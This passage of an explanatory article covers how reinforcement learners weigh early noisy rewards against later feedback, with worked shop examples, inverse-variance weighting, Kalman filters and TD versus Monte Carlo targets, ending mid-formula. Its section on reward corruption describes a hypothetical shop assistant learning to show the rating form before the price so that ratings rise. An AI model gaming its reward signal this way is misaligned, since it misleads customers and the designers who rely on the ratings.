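# Resolving conflicts between early noisy reward signals and later reliable feedback in reinforcement learning

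## Reward signals and the ways they can disagree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. It adjusts so that actions with high scores become more likely, without ever being shown the correct action. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn from food, pain or money. In both settings, a single action often gets two scores, one almost at once and another later that may be closer to what matters. For example, a website counts clicks within seconds and refunds after weeks. When the two scores favour different actions, the learner needs a rule for how far to trust each.

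### The learning loop

At each step the learner, or agent, is in a state, meaning everything about its situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the loop begins again. Since an action may pay off only later, the agent's task is to increase the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* interprets 1 − γ as the probability that an animal dies at each step. The discounted return then equals the undiscounted total reward the animal can expect to collect before it dies.

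An agent cannot see the return at the moment it acts, so it keeps a value estimate, its current prediction of the return from a state or action. Learning consists of correcting these estimates. After each experience the agent compares its estimate with a target, such as the reward it has just received. The difference, target minus estimate, is the prediction error, and the basic update is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error.

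The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose an agent values an action at 0.5, and the action brings a reward of 0.8 with no later rewards. The prediction error is 0.3, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.53. A second reward of 0.8 raises it to 0.557, and each further one closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The rule makes the same update regardless of where the target came from or whether 0.8 was correct.

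### Two scores for the same advice

Take an assistant on a shop's website that recommends either product A or product B. The customer rates the advice on the spot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a month later reports on the same scale how the purchase turned out. The averages are these:

| Product | Rating at once | Outcome after a month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An assistant that learns from ratings ends up recommending A, while one that learns from outcomes recommends B, even though both apply the update rule correctly.

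The rating is an early signal, which is reward information that arrives before the outcome it is supposed to measure. The report a month later is later feedback. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learner, and the true reward is the quantity the designers want maximised. For this shop, the true reward is how well the purchase serves the customer. The learner may never receive it directly, and even the later report is only somebody's account of it.

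An obvious compromise is to feed both numbers into one estimate as they arrive. B then settles at 0.6 whatever the mix. A fluctuates around 0.3 + 0.5w, where w is the share of readings that are ratings, and overtakes B once w passes 0.6. If every customer both rates and reports, w is 0.5 and the assistant recommends B. If all of them rate but only half report, two thirds of the readings are ratings, A climbs to about 0.63, and the assistant recommends A. The response rate changes the recommendation even though the quality of the products and the accuracy of the scores stay the same.

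### Noise, bias, corruption and delay

A better rule has to start from why the two scores differ, and there are several possible reasons, with different remedies.

Some of the difference may be noise, random error that averages out over repeated readings. One buyer of A clicks 0.7 because the train is late, and another 0.9 because it is Friday. If single ratings scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of a hundred independent ratings has a standard error of 0.02. Noise can easily explain one odd rating, but not a gap of 0.5 that persists over thousands of customers.

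Bias is systematic error, and averaging more readings does not remove it. For example, customers might rate the charm of the assistant's description of A rather than A itself. The mean rating would then be well above the true reward, and ten thousand more ratings would only make the estimate of that inflated mean more precise.

Reward corruption is a mismatch between observed and true reward that need not average out and that may depend on what the agent does. Say the assistant can choose when the rating form appears, and stumbles on the fact that customers rate A higher if the form comes up before the price does. The update rule reinforces that timing just as it would reinforce better advice. A biased thermometer reads two degrees high all day, whereas here the learner's own behaviour moves the reading. (The formal model of corrupt reward, which makes precise when more data cannot help,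 builds on this difference.)

Delay can reduce reward even when the later feedback is accurate, because the monthly report could arrive after the assistant has advised another thousand customers using ratings alone. If the reports are right, each customer steered to A instead of B loses 0.3 units of true reward, for a total loss of 300 over the month. This shortfall against the best available policy (a rule for choosing actions) is called regret.

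Later feedback can also suffer from the first three faults, so its later date isn't enough to show that it is more reliable. Suppose 800 of 1,000 buyers of A are happy, with a true outcome of 0.9, and the other 200 have a product that failed, with an outcome of 0. If 5% of the happy buyers and 40% of the unhappy ones answer a survey, the shop receives 40 reports of 0.9 and 80 reports of 0, which average 0.3. The true average for A is 0.72. The early rating of 0.8 was therefore closer to the truth than the later average was. If B's figure of 0.6 is accurate, A was also the better recommendation.

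### Expectation as an early signal

Besides the customer, the learner's own value estimate is a source of early information, because many algorithms use it as a target before any outcome is known.

Animal experiments show this effect. After an animal learns that a light precedes food, the experimenter plays a tone before the light and gives no food. The animal begins to respond to the tone, even though the tone was never paired with food. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the first cue, here the light, as "a kind of proxy" for the reward to come. Temporal-difference learning reproduces this by moving an estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. In the shop, suppose the assistant has found with other products that customers who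 leave pleased report outcomes of about 0.7. When a buyer of A leaves pleased, the assistant can use 0.7 as a target immediately. Ignoring discounting, an estimate of 0.5 moves to 0.52, a month before the 0.3 arrives.

In the tone experiment, this expectation is wrong because the tone signals that the light will come without food. According to the textbook, the tone's raised value is temporary, and with more pairings the animals' response shifts from anticipation to inhibition. In this case, enough later feedback corrects the early signal.

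Learning from a reward also depends on what the learner expected. The same textbook gives the example of a barista whose two regulars each tip a dollar. When they come in together, she expects two dollars. If she gets one, the prediction error is −1, and she lowers her forecast for each of them. Similarly, laboratory animals that are trained on two cues separately and then rewarded on trials with both cues together respond more weakly to each cue than they would have without the combined trials.

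A learned expectation can even keep a person from receiving the reward that would revise it. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, points out in *Reward function design* that many people avoid ever trying a highly addictive drug, although taking it would trigger a strong innate reward. Their learned estimate governs the choice, so the reward never gets a chance to revise that estimate. Byrnes adds that for some plans a correction after the fact comes too late anyway. The person as a whole might still count as a reward maximiser of a sort. The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes one component that acts on learned desires and another that continually adjusts those desires to fit the reward function. In that model, whether the person maximises reward depends on which component one is describing.

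### Reward as goal, reward as evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that a true reward exists and that ratings can differ from it. Much of reinforcement learning theory does not need that assumption. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, as quoted in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), contains the "reward hypothesis" that all we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal the agent receives.

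Read strictly, this leaves no conflict to resolve in the shop example. If the rating is the reward, A is the right recommendation, and the monthly report is not part of the goal. If both numbers are rewards, the agent adds them up. A is worth 0.8 + 0.3γ and B is worth 0.6 + 0.6γ, where γ is the discount factor over a month, so B is better when γ exceeds two thirds. This calculation trades earlier reward against later reward without requiring the agent to decide which number is correct.

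In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) defends the opposite reading for human and animal minds. He starts from two demands on whatever serves as reward in us. It should be simple enough to match innate signals such as the taste of sugar, and it should be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. If reward is just the innate signals, then science and love are only means to more of them, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as one's children flourishing, there is a threat of regress, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already needs something to aim at.

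He proposes separating the two roles. Reward signals update the agent by providing evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls "basic value" or, alternatively, "true reward", and this quantity is what the agent aims at. He compares this to sight, where a signal on the retina updates our sense of how far away an object is, but we represent the distance, not the retina. Formally, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, and the agent receives only observations whose probabilities depend on θ. It revises its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule and values actions by averaging over the remaining possibilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. An earlier forum essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, made a similar proposal, comparing reward signals to a screen through which we see our own values.

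On this reading, A's two scores are observations of the same unknown, and both could come from a weak product with a charming description or a decent product whose unhappy buyers answer most of the surveys. Evidence can also come in forms other than reward. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a donut, reads "600 calories", and wants it less. A laboratory test of A's battery could lower the assistant's estimate of A in the same way.

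Defenders of reward as goal have replies. One is that learning needs a fixed standard. Interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, in September 2025, Sutton argued that prior knowledge about the right thing to do can be checked only because "we have a definition" of what the right thing is. A hidden θ offers no such check, since every inference about it leans on an assumption about how signals relate to θ. A second reply is that the shop simply wrote down the wrong reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward number has no meaning on its own and acquires one through the preferences it expresses. The ratings then express one goal and the outcomes another, and choosing between them is the designers' job. (The preferences may belong to the agent or to somebody else. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023)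 calls the agent's own goals "subjective" and those an outside designer sets "objective".)

A single reward function cannot always capture what designers want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues, shows that preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility, plus a fifth about how preferences behave over time, before reward can capture them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that this excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared or traded off. For example, if a shopkeeper refuses to say how much pleasant advice is worth relative to durable products, no single reward function can capture what the shopkeeper wants from the assistant.

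Byrnes raises a different objection. He uses "reward function" to mean whatever fills that slot in a given algorithm, and he treats what the trained agent ends up caring about as a separate question. When a commenter distinguished reward as goal from reward as evidence, Byrnes asked him to name algorithms of each kind. The commenter, who signs as paul dfr and is evidently de Font-Reaulx, gave temporal-difference learning as an example of reward as goal. He knew of no well-known algorithm that fitted reward as evidence well, only Bayesian methods that might be adapted and some related work on inferring human preferences.

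That is a gap, but the evidential reading still seems more useful for engineered learners. Suppose the designers accept the second reply and declare the monthly reports to be the reward. The assistant still has to advise customers during the month, and the designers will still want it to use the ratings. The ratings are then evidence about something else, whatever they are called. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, reaches the compatible view that reward functions learned from data are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimise. The paper adds that its own strict definitions weaken this conclusion.

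An agent that treats reward as evidence can still be misled by it. De Font-Reaulx shows that the ordinary temporal-difference update still converges on the right values if the signal is correct on average in each situation and the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state. Under those conditions, noise is harmless in the long run. In his example of failure, the agent's basic value is healthy eating but its signal is sugar, so it never converges on the right values, however much it eats. In the shop, at least one of the two scores for product A is also wrong on average, and the update rule cannot identify which.

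## Weighting noisy signals by their reliability

If two scores differ only because of noise, both are correct on average, and we can calculate exactly how much weight to give each. Bias in the early score changes those weights, which matters most when a learner has collected many early scores.

### The best weight for two readings

Suppose the shop's customers now rate and report on a ten-point scale, and call a product's true reward θ. A rating equals θ plus a random error with variance σE². The later report equals θ plus a separate random error with variance σL². (Variance is the average squared error around the mean, so a variance of 4 means that readings are typically about 2 points off.) The learner gives the rating a weight w and the report the rest:

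estimate = w × rating + (1 − w) × report.

Any w produces an estimate that is right on average, because wθ + (1 − w)θ = θ. The learner can therefore choose w purely to reduce scatter. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is

w²σE² + (1 − w)²σL².

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) finds its lowest point by setting the slope, 2wσE² − 2(1 − w)σL², to zero. The result is

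w = σL² / (σE² + σL²).

Each signal's weight is proportional to one over its variance, hence the name inverse-variance weighting.

Let σE² be 4 and σL² be 1. Then w is 0.2, and a rating of 9 followed by a report of 6 gives an estimate of 6.6. The variance of this estimate is 0.8, compared with 1 for the report alone and 4 for the rating alone, so including the noisy rating still improves the estimate a little. The report gets four times the weight because it is four times as precise, not because it came later. If it were as noisy as the rating, the two would get equal weight.

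### Adding a bias

Now suppose customers overrate products by b points on average, while the reports stay unbiased. The natural measure of quality is then the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and θ, which counts bias as well as scatter. It equals

w²(σE² + b²) + (1 − w)²σL²,

and the same calculation gives

w = σL² / (σE² + b² + σL²).

The squared bias is added to the early variance. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) give a more general version in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that also allows for correlated errors. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) has the same sum of two variances and a squared bias. In that paper, the possibly biased readings come from clinic visits during the pandemic, which older and frailer patients may have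 missed.

With b = 2, the best weight on a single rating falls from 0.2 to 0.11. But a learner that keeps using 0.2 loses little accuracy. Its mean squared error is 0.96, still below the 1.0 it would get from the report alone.

The trouble starts when the learner averages many ratings before combining them with one report. Averaging n independent ratings divides the noise variance by n and leaves the bias where it was:

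| Ratings averaged | Weight if the learner ignores the bias | Its mean squared error | Best weight | Mean squared error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.33 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 3.74 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With just two ratings, the learner that ignores the bias would do better to discard them. With a hundred, its error is about 3.7, nearly all of it from the bias. It correctly calculates that the noise in its average has a variance of only 0.04, so it puts almost all its weight on a number that is 2 points too high. Extra ratings increase the harm from an unmodelled bias because they shrink the only part of the error that the learner takes into account. At the right weight, extra ratings do no harm, but their benefit levels off because no number of them brings the error below 0.8.

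A learner that ignores the bias does better than one that uses the report alone only if b² is smaller than σE²/n + σL². The bias can therefore be up to about 2.2 points with one rating, but only about 1.02 with a hundred. Oberst and colleagues call this kind of limit the bias threshold.

### Estimating the bias

If the shop knows that customers overrate by exactly 2 points, it should subtract 2 from every rating. Combining a hundred corrected ratings with one report then gives a mean squared error of about 0.04. The bias-adjusted weight is for a shop that knows less, such as when it knows roughly how large the bias is but not its direction, or when the bias differs from product to product. In the second case, b² is the average squared bias.

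A shop that knows neither can estimate b by averaging the difference between rating and report over cases in which both have arrived, because the true reward cancels out. With independent errors, each difference has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A single pair estimates a bias of 2 with a standard error of 2.2, which is close to useless, but a hundred pairs reduce the standard error to 0.22. If the shop subtracts that estimate from each of a hundred ratings of a new product and combines them with one report, the mean squared error is about 0.08, a tenth of the lowest it could reach by adjusting the weight alone.

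This gain depends on the new product having the same bias as the old ones. Within a single batch of paired cases, the correction is circular, because the average rating minus the average gap is just the average report. (Combining a proxy with a sample of true outcomes, a later subject, relies on the same arithmetic.)

The gap also doesn't show which signal is wrong. In the earlier survey example, unhappy buyers of A were so much more likely to answer that the reports averaged 0.3 when the true value was 0.72. A learner that trusts those reports would conclude that the ratings, at 0.8, are 0.5 too high, although they were off by only 0.08. Subtracting 0.5 from the ratings of other products would extend the survey's error to them. The formula needs at least one signal whose bias is zero or known, and the paired data cannot establish that.

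Some methods estimate the bias from the same two numbers they combine. The simplest, which Oberst and colleagues use as a reference, replaces b² in the weight formula with the squared gap between the signals. If a hundred ratings average 8 and the one report is 6, the gap is 2 and the ratings get a weight of 0.20. If the truth is 6 but the report comes out at 7.5, the gap is only 0.5, the weight on the ratings rises to 0.78, and the estimate is 7.9. The ratings therefore get the most weight when the report's error is in the same direction as their bias.

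No method of this kind can avoid the problem entirely. Oberst and colleagues cite a classic statistical result that no estimator of a single normal mean always beats the sample average. A combination that does better than the unbiased signal when the bias is small must therefore do worse at some larger bias. They simulated the reference method and several rivals, repeating each setting 10,000 times. With two independent signals of equal variance, the reference method improved on the unbiased signal as long as the bias stayed below a threshold of about twice the signal's standard error. Most methods did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to hurt but still hard to detect. When the bias was very large, the reference method detected the gap and fell back on the unbiased signal. Its threshold was the highest in every setting they tried, although some rivals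 gained more when the bias was near zero.

### Unknown variances and shared errors

The weights so far also assume that the learner knows both variances. Moderate mistakes in the variances add little error. A learner that believes σE² is 2 when it is really 4 gives an unbiased rating a weight of 0.33, and its error rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The learner can estimate the variance from the scatter of repeated ratings of the same product, but it can't detect bias this way. A hundred ratings close to 8 would look equally reliable whether the product deserves an 8 or a 6.

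Independence is a more fragile assumption, particularly when the same customer supplies both scores. A cheerful person may rate generously today and report generously in a month. If c is the covariance of the two errors, a measure of how far they move together, the formula of Oberst and colleagues becomes

w = (σL² − c) / (σE² + b² + σL² − 2c).

With variances of 4 and 1, no bias and a correlation of 0.5, c equals 1 and the best weight on the rating is zero. The rating still tracks the product's quality, but it adds nothing to the report. At a correlation of 0.75, the best weight is −0.25. A high rating then mostly indicates that the customer is in a generous mood, so the learner should adjust the report downward.

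Ratings of the same product can also share errors, perhaps because everyone saw the same flattering photograph. If the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of 0.25, the average of a hundred ratings has a variance of 1.03 instead of 0.04. The shared error acts like a bias for that product, so a learner that assumes independence will overweight the ratings in the way the table shows. Correlation between the errors in a customer's rating and report is helpful, because the shared error drops out when the shop subtracts one from the other. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of each gap falls from 5 to 3, so the shop needs fewer pairs to measure the bias.

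### From weights to a learning rate

A reinforcement learner usually receives readings one at a time and can't store them all. It has a current estimate and a new reading, and it can treat these as the two signals to combine. Let P be the variance of its current estimate, meaning how uncertain it is about the value, and let σ² be the noise variance of the new reading. Inverse-variance weighting gives the new reading a weight of

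learning rate = P / (P + σ²).

The estimate then moves by the learning rate times the prediction error, as in the basic update rule. Afterwards P shrinks to (1 − learning rate) × P. This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks both an estimate and its uncertainty. The learning rate rises with uncertainty about the value and falls with noise in the signal.

Suppose the assistant starts with an estimate of 5 for a new product, with variance 4. A rating of 9 arrives with noise variance 4. The learning rate is 0.5, so the estimate rises to 7 and its variance falls to 2. Then a report of 6 arrives with noise variance 1. The learning rate is now two thirds, so the estimate drops to 6.33. If the report had come first, the learning rates would have been 0.8 and 0.17, and the final estimate would still have been 6.33. When the true reward is fixed and the variances are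 correct, the order of arrival doesn't affect the final estimate.

*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* uses the same filter to explain two findings about animals. Animals usually learn about a cue more slowly if only some of its appearances bring food, which fits a higher σ². They also take longer to learn that a cue predicts food if they have already met it many times with nothing following it. The basic update rule cannot explain this second effect, known as latent inhibition, because an animal that expects nothing and gets nothing has no prediction error to learn from. In the Kalman filter, each of those early trials still lowers P, which reduces the learning rate on later trials.

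The same mechanism can let a biased early signal distort the estimate. Suppose that a hundred ratings average 8 for a product that deserves 6. A filter that starts as before, with an estimate of 5 and a variance of 4, ends with an estimate of 7.97 and a variance P of about 0.04. The first accurate report then gets a learning rate of 0.038, so a score of 6 lowers the estimate only to 7.90. It would take about 25 such reports to bring the estimate halfway down to 6. This is the same case as the last row of the table, worked through one update at a time.

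### Learning rates in a changing world

If the true reward never changes, P keeps shrinking and the learning rate tends towards zero. This is right for a product that stays the same. But if the manufacturer switches to cheaper parts, a learner with a near-zero rate will keep recommending the product long after the reports turn bad. Newer readings should then count for more, because the older ones describe the product before the switch.

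The Kalman filter in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* handles change by assuming that the mean outcome takes a small random step after every trial. The variance of that step, the drift variance, is added to P each time. P therefore eventually stops shrinking, and the learning rate settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. With a noise variance of 4 and a drift variance of 0.2, the learning rate settles at 0.2. Raising the drift variance to 2 increases it to 0.5, and also raising the noise variance to 40 brings it back to 0.2. In *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*, a simulated learner that corrects its movements also adapted more slowly when its feedback was ten times as noisy.

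Drift also reduces the weight that later feedback should get. A report that arrives today may describe a purchase made a month ago. If the product's true reward drifts with a variance of 0.1 per day, thirty days add 3 to the report's own variance of 1. The report is then no better as evidence about the current product than a rating given today with a variance of 4. If the ratings are also unbiased, the two should get roughly equal weight.

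All this presumes that the learner knows how fast things are changing. An older idea from psychology, the Pearce–Hall rule, gets by without that knowledge. It lets surprise set the learning rate, on the view that an animal should attend to cues whose consequences it cannot yet predict. (According to the review *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a rival theory by Mackintosh goes the other way and has learning increase for cues that have proved reliable.) Modern versions combine Pearce–Hall with the basic update. In *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning*, a study of how people learn which cues precede pain, the two steps are

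new V = V + κα(R − V)

new α = η|R − V| + (1 − η)α.

V is the value estimate, R is the outcome, and κ and η are constants between 0 and 1. The associability, α, is a running average of the absolute size of recent prediction errors. A run of large errors raises α and speeds up learning, and α falls once V predicts R well.

The rule's weakness is that noise also produces surprise. If the outcome is 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, the average absolute error is 0.5 for any V between 0 and 1, so α stays around 0.5. Because the coin never changes, the learning rate should instead keep falling towards zero. Averaging the surprise over more trials helps somewhat. *Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning* compared five models of human choices in which the learning rate could vary. The best fit was a Pearce–Hall variant that smooths the surprise signal,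 which should reduce fluctuations when outcomes are merely random.

Volatility models estimate the rate of change explicitly. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) built a Bayesian learner that tracks the probability of reward, the volatility (how fast that probability tends to change), and how much the volatility itself is likely to change. A history of surprising outcomes raises the learner's estimate of volatility, which makes its estimate of the current probability less certain and so raises its effective learning rate.

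They then compared the Bayesian learner with 18 people, who chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time, but it switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, and the Bayesian learner's rates were within one standard error of theirs. The Bayesian learner also predicted 87% of their choices, without any learning rate fitted to the data. A standard model with one fitted rate per person predicted 85%, and one with a separate rate for each phase predicted 86%. The margins were small, but the statistical fit clearly favoured the Bayesian learner.

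Other experiments found similar results. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* found that rats had higher learning rates in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* found that people keep separate learning rates for wins and losses, and raise the rate for whichever is more volatile. This last result is the closest to the shop's problem, since it suggests that a learner can separately estimate how informative each of two feedback streams is.

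These experiments leave open whether people can tell change from noise. In the study by Behrens and colleagues, the favoured colour was about equally reliable in both phases, so a large surprise was a fair sign of change. When noise can vary as well, a surprising outcome may mean that the world has changed, in which case the learner should learn faster, or that the signal has become noisier, in which case it should learn more slowly. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* describes a learner that estimates volatility and noise together and adjusts its learning rate in the right direction for each. According to the paper, this learner matches the earlier volatility models when the noise stays fixed, so a standard volatility experiment can't show which kind of learner a person is. A simpler option is the volatile Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw (2020) presented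 in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*. It adds a second error-correcting rule that learns the volatility, much as Pearce–Hall hybrids learn α.

### Noise in the reward and noise in the state

So far we have assumed that each score is matched to the right product. In practice, the learner may misidentify its situation. For example, if the assistant cannot distinguish beginners from experts, it may credit an expert's rating to its advice for beginners. Such mistakes might average out.

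Mistakes about which state produced a reward can bias a learner's value estimates however long it learns, as Larsen, Leslie and colleagues (2010) showed in *Posterior Weighted Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*. Suppose two states have average rewards of 6 and 2, and the learner identifies the state correctly 70% of the time. If it credits each reward to the state it believes it is in, its estimates settle around 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 and 3.2. Splitting each reward between the states in proportion to the learner's confidence brings the estimates even closer together, at about 4.3 and 3.7. Posterior weighting can reach the right values because it uses the reward as evidence about the state. A reward near 6 probably came from the first state, whatever the learner initially believed. In simulations, this method found the correct values at most levels of confidence, although at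 low confidence it sometimes assigned them to the wrong states.

It can also fail badly when the environment changes. For example, a learner may be sure that a certain response pays off in the light state and never in the dark one. If the experimenter reverses the rule without warning, the learner sees a light patch, makes its usual response and gets nothing. It concludes that the patch must have been dark and leaves its values unchanged. Because the learner treats feedback that contradicts the old rule as evidence that it misperceived the patch, it can keep the mistaken rule indefinitely.

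Experimenters in Bristol and Western Australia tested which of these rules people follow. Participants saw a patch of black and white dots and clicked on a circle or a square, one of which was correct for light patches and the other for dark ones. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the experimenters set the mix of dots so that each person could judge the patch correctly about 65% of the time. A correct click always earned money. After 100 trials, the rule reversed without warning for half of the participants. Eleven of those 12 improved over the remaining 100 trials, but only eight finished above chance.

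The second experiment compared uncertainty about the state with uncertainty about the reward. For 31 people, the patches were ambiguous, with a target accuracy of 70%, and the rewards were reliable. For 30 others, the patches were plainly black or white, but a correct click was rewarded only 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. A perfect learner would earn about the same in either group. In the last 20 trials before the reversal, 26 of the 31 people with ambiguous patches scored above chance, compared with 22 of the 30 with noisy rewards. After the reversal, 20 of the 31 both improved and ended above chance, compared with half of the noisy-reward group.

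The simple rule, which picks one reading of the patch and updates only that state, was the best fit for 14 of the people with ambiguous patches. Posterior weighting was the best fit for seven, mostly people who adapted slowly or not at all. A third model, in which people choose by recalling a small sample of past payoffs, was the best fit for none. With noisy rewards, the first two models become the same ordinary update rule, which was the best fit for 16 people, while the sampling model was the best fit for eight. So most people seem to learn in a way that gives somewhat wrong values but recovers from a reversal. In a task with two responses, wrong values can be harmless as long as the better response keeps the higher value.

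The fitted learning rates were almost identical in the two groups, with medians of 0.34 and 0.33, but people with noisy rewards explored more. They clicked more often on the response they currently valued less, which cost them money. They may have been looking for patterns in random variation. The comparison is not perfectly even, because people with ambiguous patches learned to judge them more accurately than the intended 70%, which lowered their uncertainty. Each update rule also had a constant learning rate, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people here adjusted their rates to volatility, as Behrens and colleagues' participants did.

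## Learned expectations against observed returns

When an agent uses its own value estimate as an early signal, the return it then observes is the later feedback. Two classic update rules are opposite extremes in how much they rely on each. Monte Carlo learning waits for the whole return and ignores the estimates along the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the bootstrapping rule from the tone and light experiments, combines one observed reward with a value estimate that replaces the rest of the return.

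### Two targets for one estimate

Write sₜ for the state at step t, rₜ for the reward that follows it, and V(s) for the value estimate of state s. The Monte Carlo target for V(sₜ) is the return up to the end of the episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The TD target is

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁).

Either target can go into the basic update rule. For TD, the prediction error is

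δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, compares the two rules using a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. It is raining when she reaches the car, so she raises her forecast of the total to 40 minutes. The forecast falls to 35 after a clear highway, rises to 40 behind a slow truck, and reaches 43, the actual length of the trip, when she turns into her street. The TD target for the office estimate is 40, which she has when she reaches the car, while the Monte Carlo target is 43, which she learns only when she gets home.

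The five TD errors on this trip are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, which is the Monte Carlo error for the office estimate. The two are always equal if the driver doesn't change her estimates until she is home (with discounting, each TD error counts γ times as much as the one before). Both rules therefore use the same errors but apply them to different estimates. Monte Carlo corrects the office estimate using all 13 minutes. TD corrects it using only the first 10, and uses the delay behind the truck to correct the estimate for leaving the highway. Information from the end of the trip then reaches the office estimate over later trips, moving back one state at a time.

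### Eight episodes, two answers

With enough data and a table entry for each state, both rules converge on the correct values of a fixed policy. With limited data, they can settle on different values, no matter how many times the agent replays it. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has seen eight episodes involving two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't discount rewards, and it replays the eight episodes until its estimates stop changing.

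Both rules estimate the value of B as 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B gave a reward of 1. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, the only return the agent has seen from A. TD estimates it as 3/4, because A led to B without a reward and the estimate for B is 3/4.

Monte Carlo's estimates minimise the squared error on the returns in the data, and for A that error is zero. TD's estimates would be exactly right under the Markov model that best fits the data. In that model, A always leads to B, B gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and what follows B doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

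If the world really is like that, TD gives the better forecast. The Monte Carlo estimate for A depends on a single return, which has a standard deviation of 0.43 when the true value is 3/4. TD's estimate uses all eight visits to B, so its standard deviation is 0.15.

But the same eight episodes also fit a world in which B is never rewarded after A and is rewarded six times in seven otherwise. A's true value is then 0, but TD would still estimate it at 3/4 however many more episodes arrived in the same proportions. The shop's assistant made this mistake when it judged pleased buyers of product A by the usual outcome for pleased customers.

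A milder case shows how the choice depends on the amount of data. Suppose B gives a reward in 65% of episodes that start in A and 75% of those that start in B, with seven episodes starting in B for each one starting in A. After one episode from A, the root-mean-square error in A's value is 0.48 for Monte Carlo and 0.18 for TD. After a hundred, it is 0.05 for Monte Carlo and 0.09 for TD. Monte Carlo becomes more accurate at about 27 episodes from A, when the noise in the observed returns has fallen to about the size of TD's bias, 0.09.

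### Targets between the two

An agent can also observe several rewards before it falls back on an estimate. The n-step return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ).

At n = 1 this is the TD target, and once n reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo target. The λ-return averages all of these, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

(1 − λ) × (Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …).

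The weight left over at the end of the episode goes to the full return. Setting λ to 0 gives TD, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. For the office estimate, the n-step returns are 40, 35, 40, 43 and 43 minutes. With λ = 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so the target is 39.1 minutes.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) applies the same average to the choice of actions. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected from that state. GAE estimates it as the λ-return minus V(sₜ), which equals a fading sum of TD errors:

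δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

On the drive home, that is 10 − 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.375, or 9.1 minutes, the gap between 39.1 and the original 30.

### Observation first, expectation later

A longer target contains more random rewards, so it has more variance. A shorter one relies more on V, so it inherits more of V's bias. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, put this trade-off into a formula. In their setting, learning proceeds in phases. In each phase the agent collects m fresh runs from every state and sets each value estimate to the average n-step return. Let Δ be the largest error in any of the estimates. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p,

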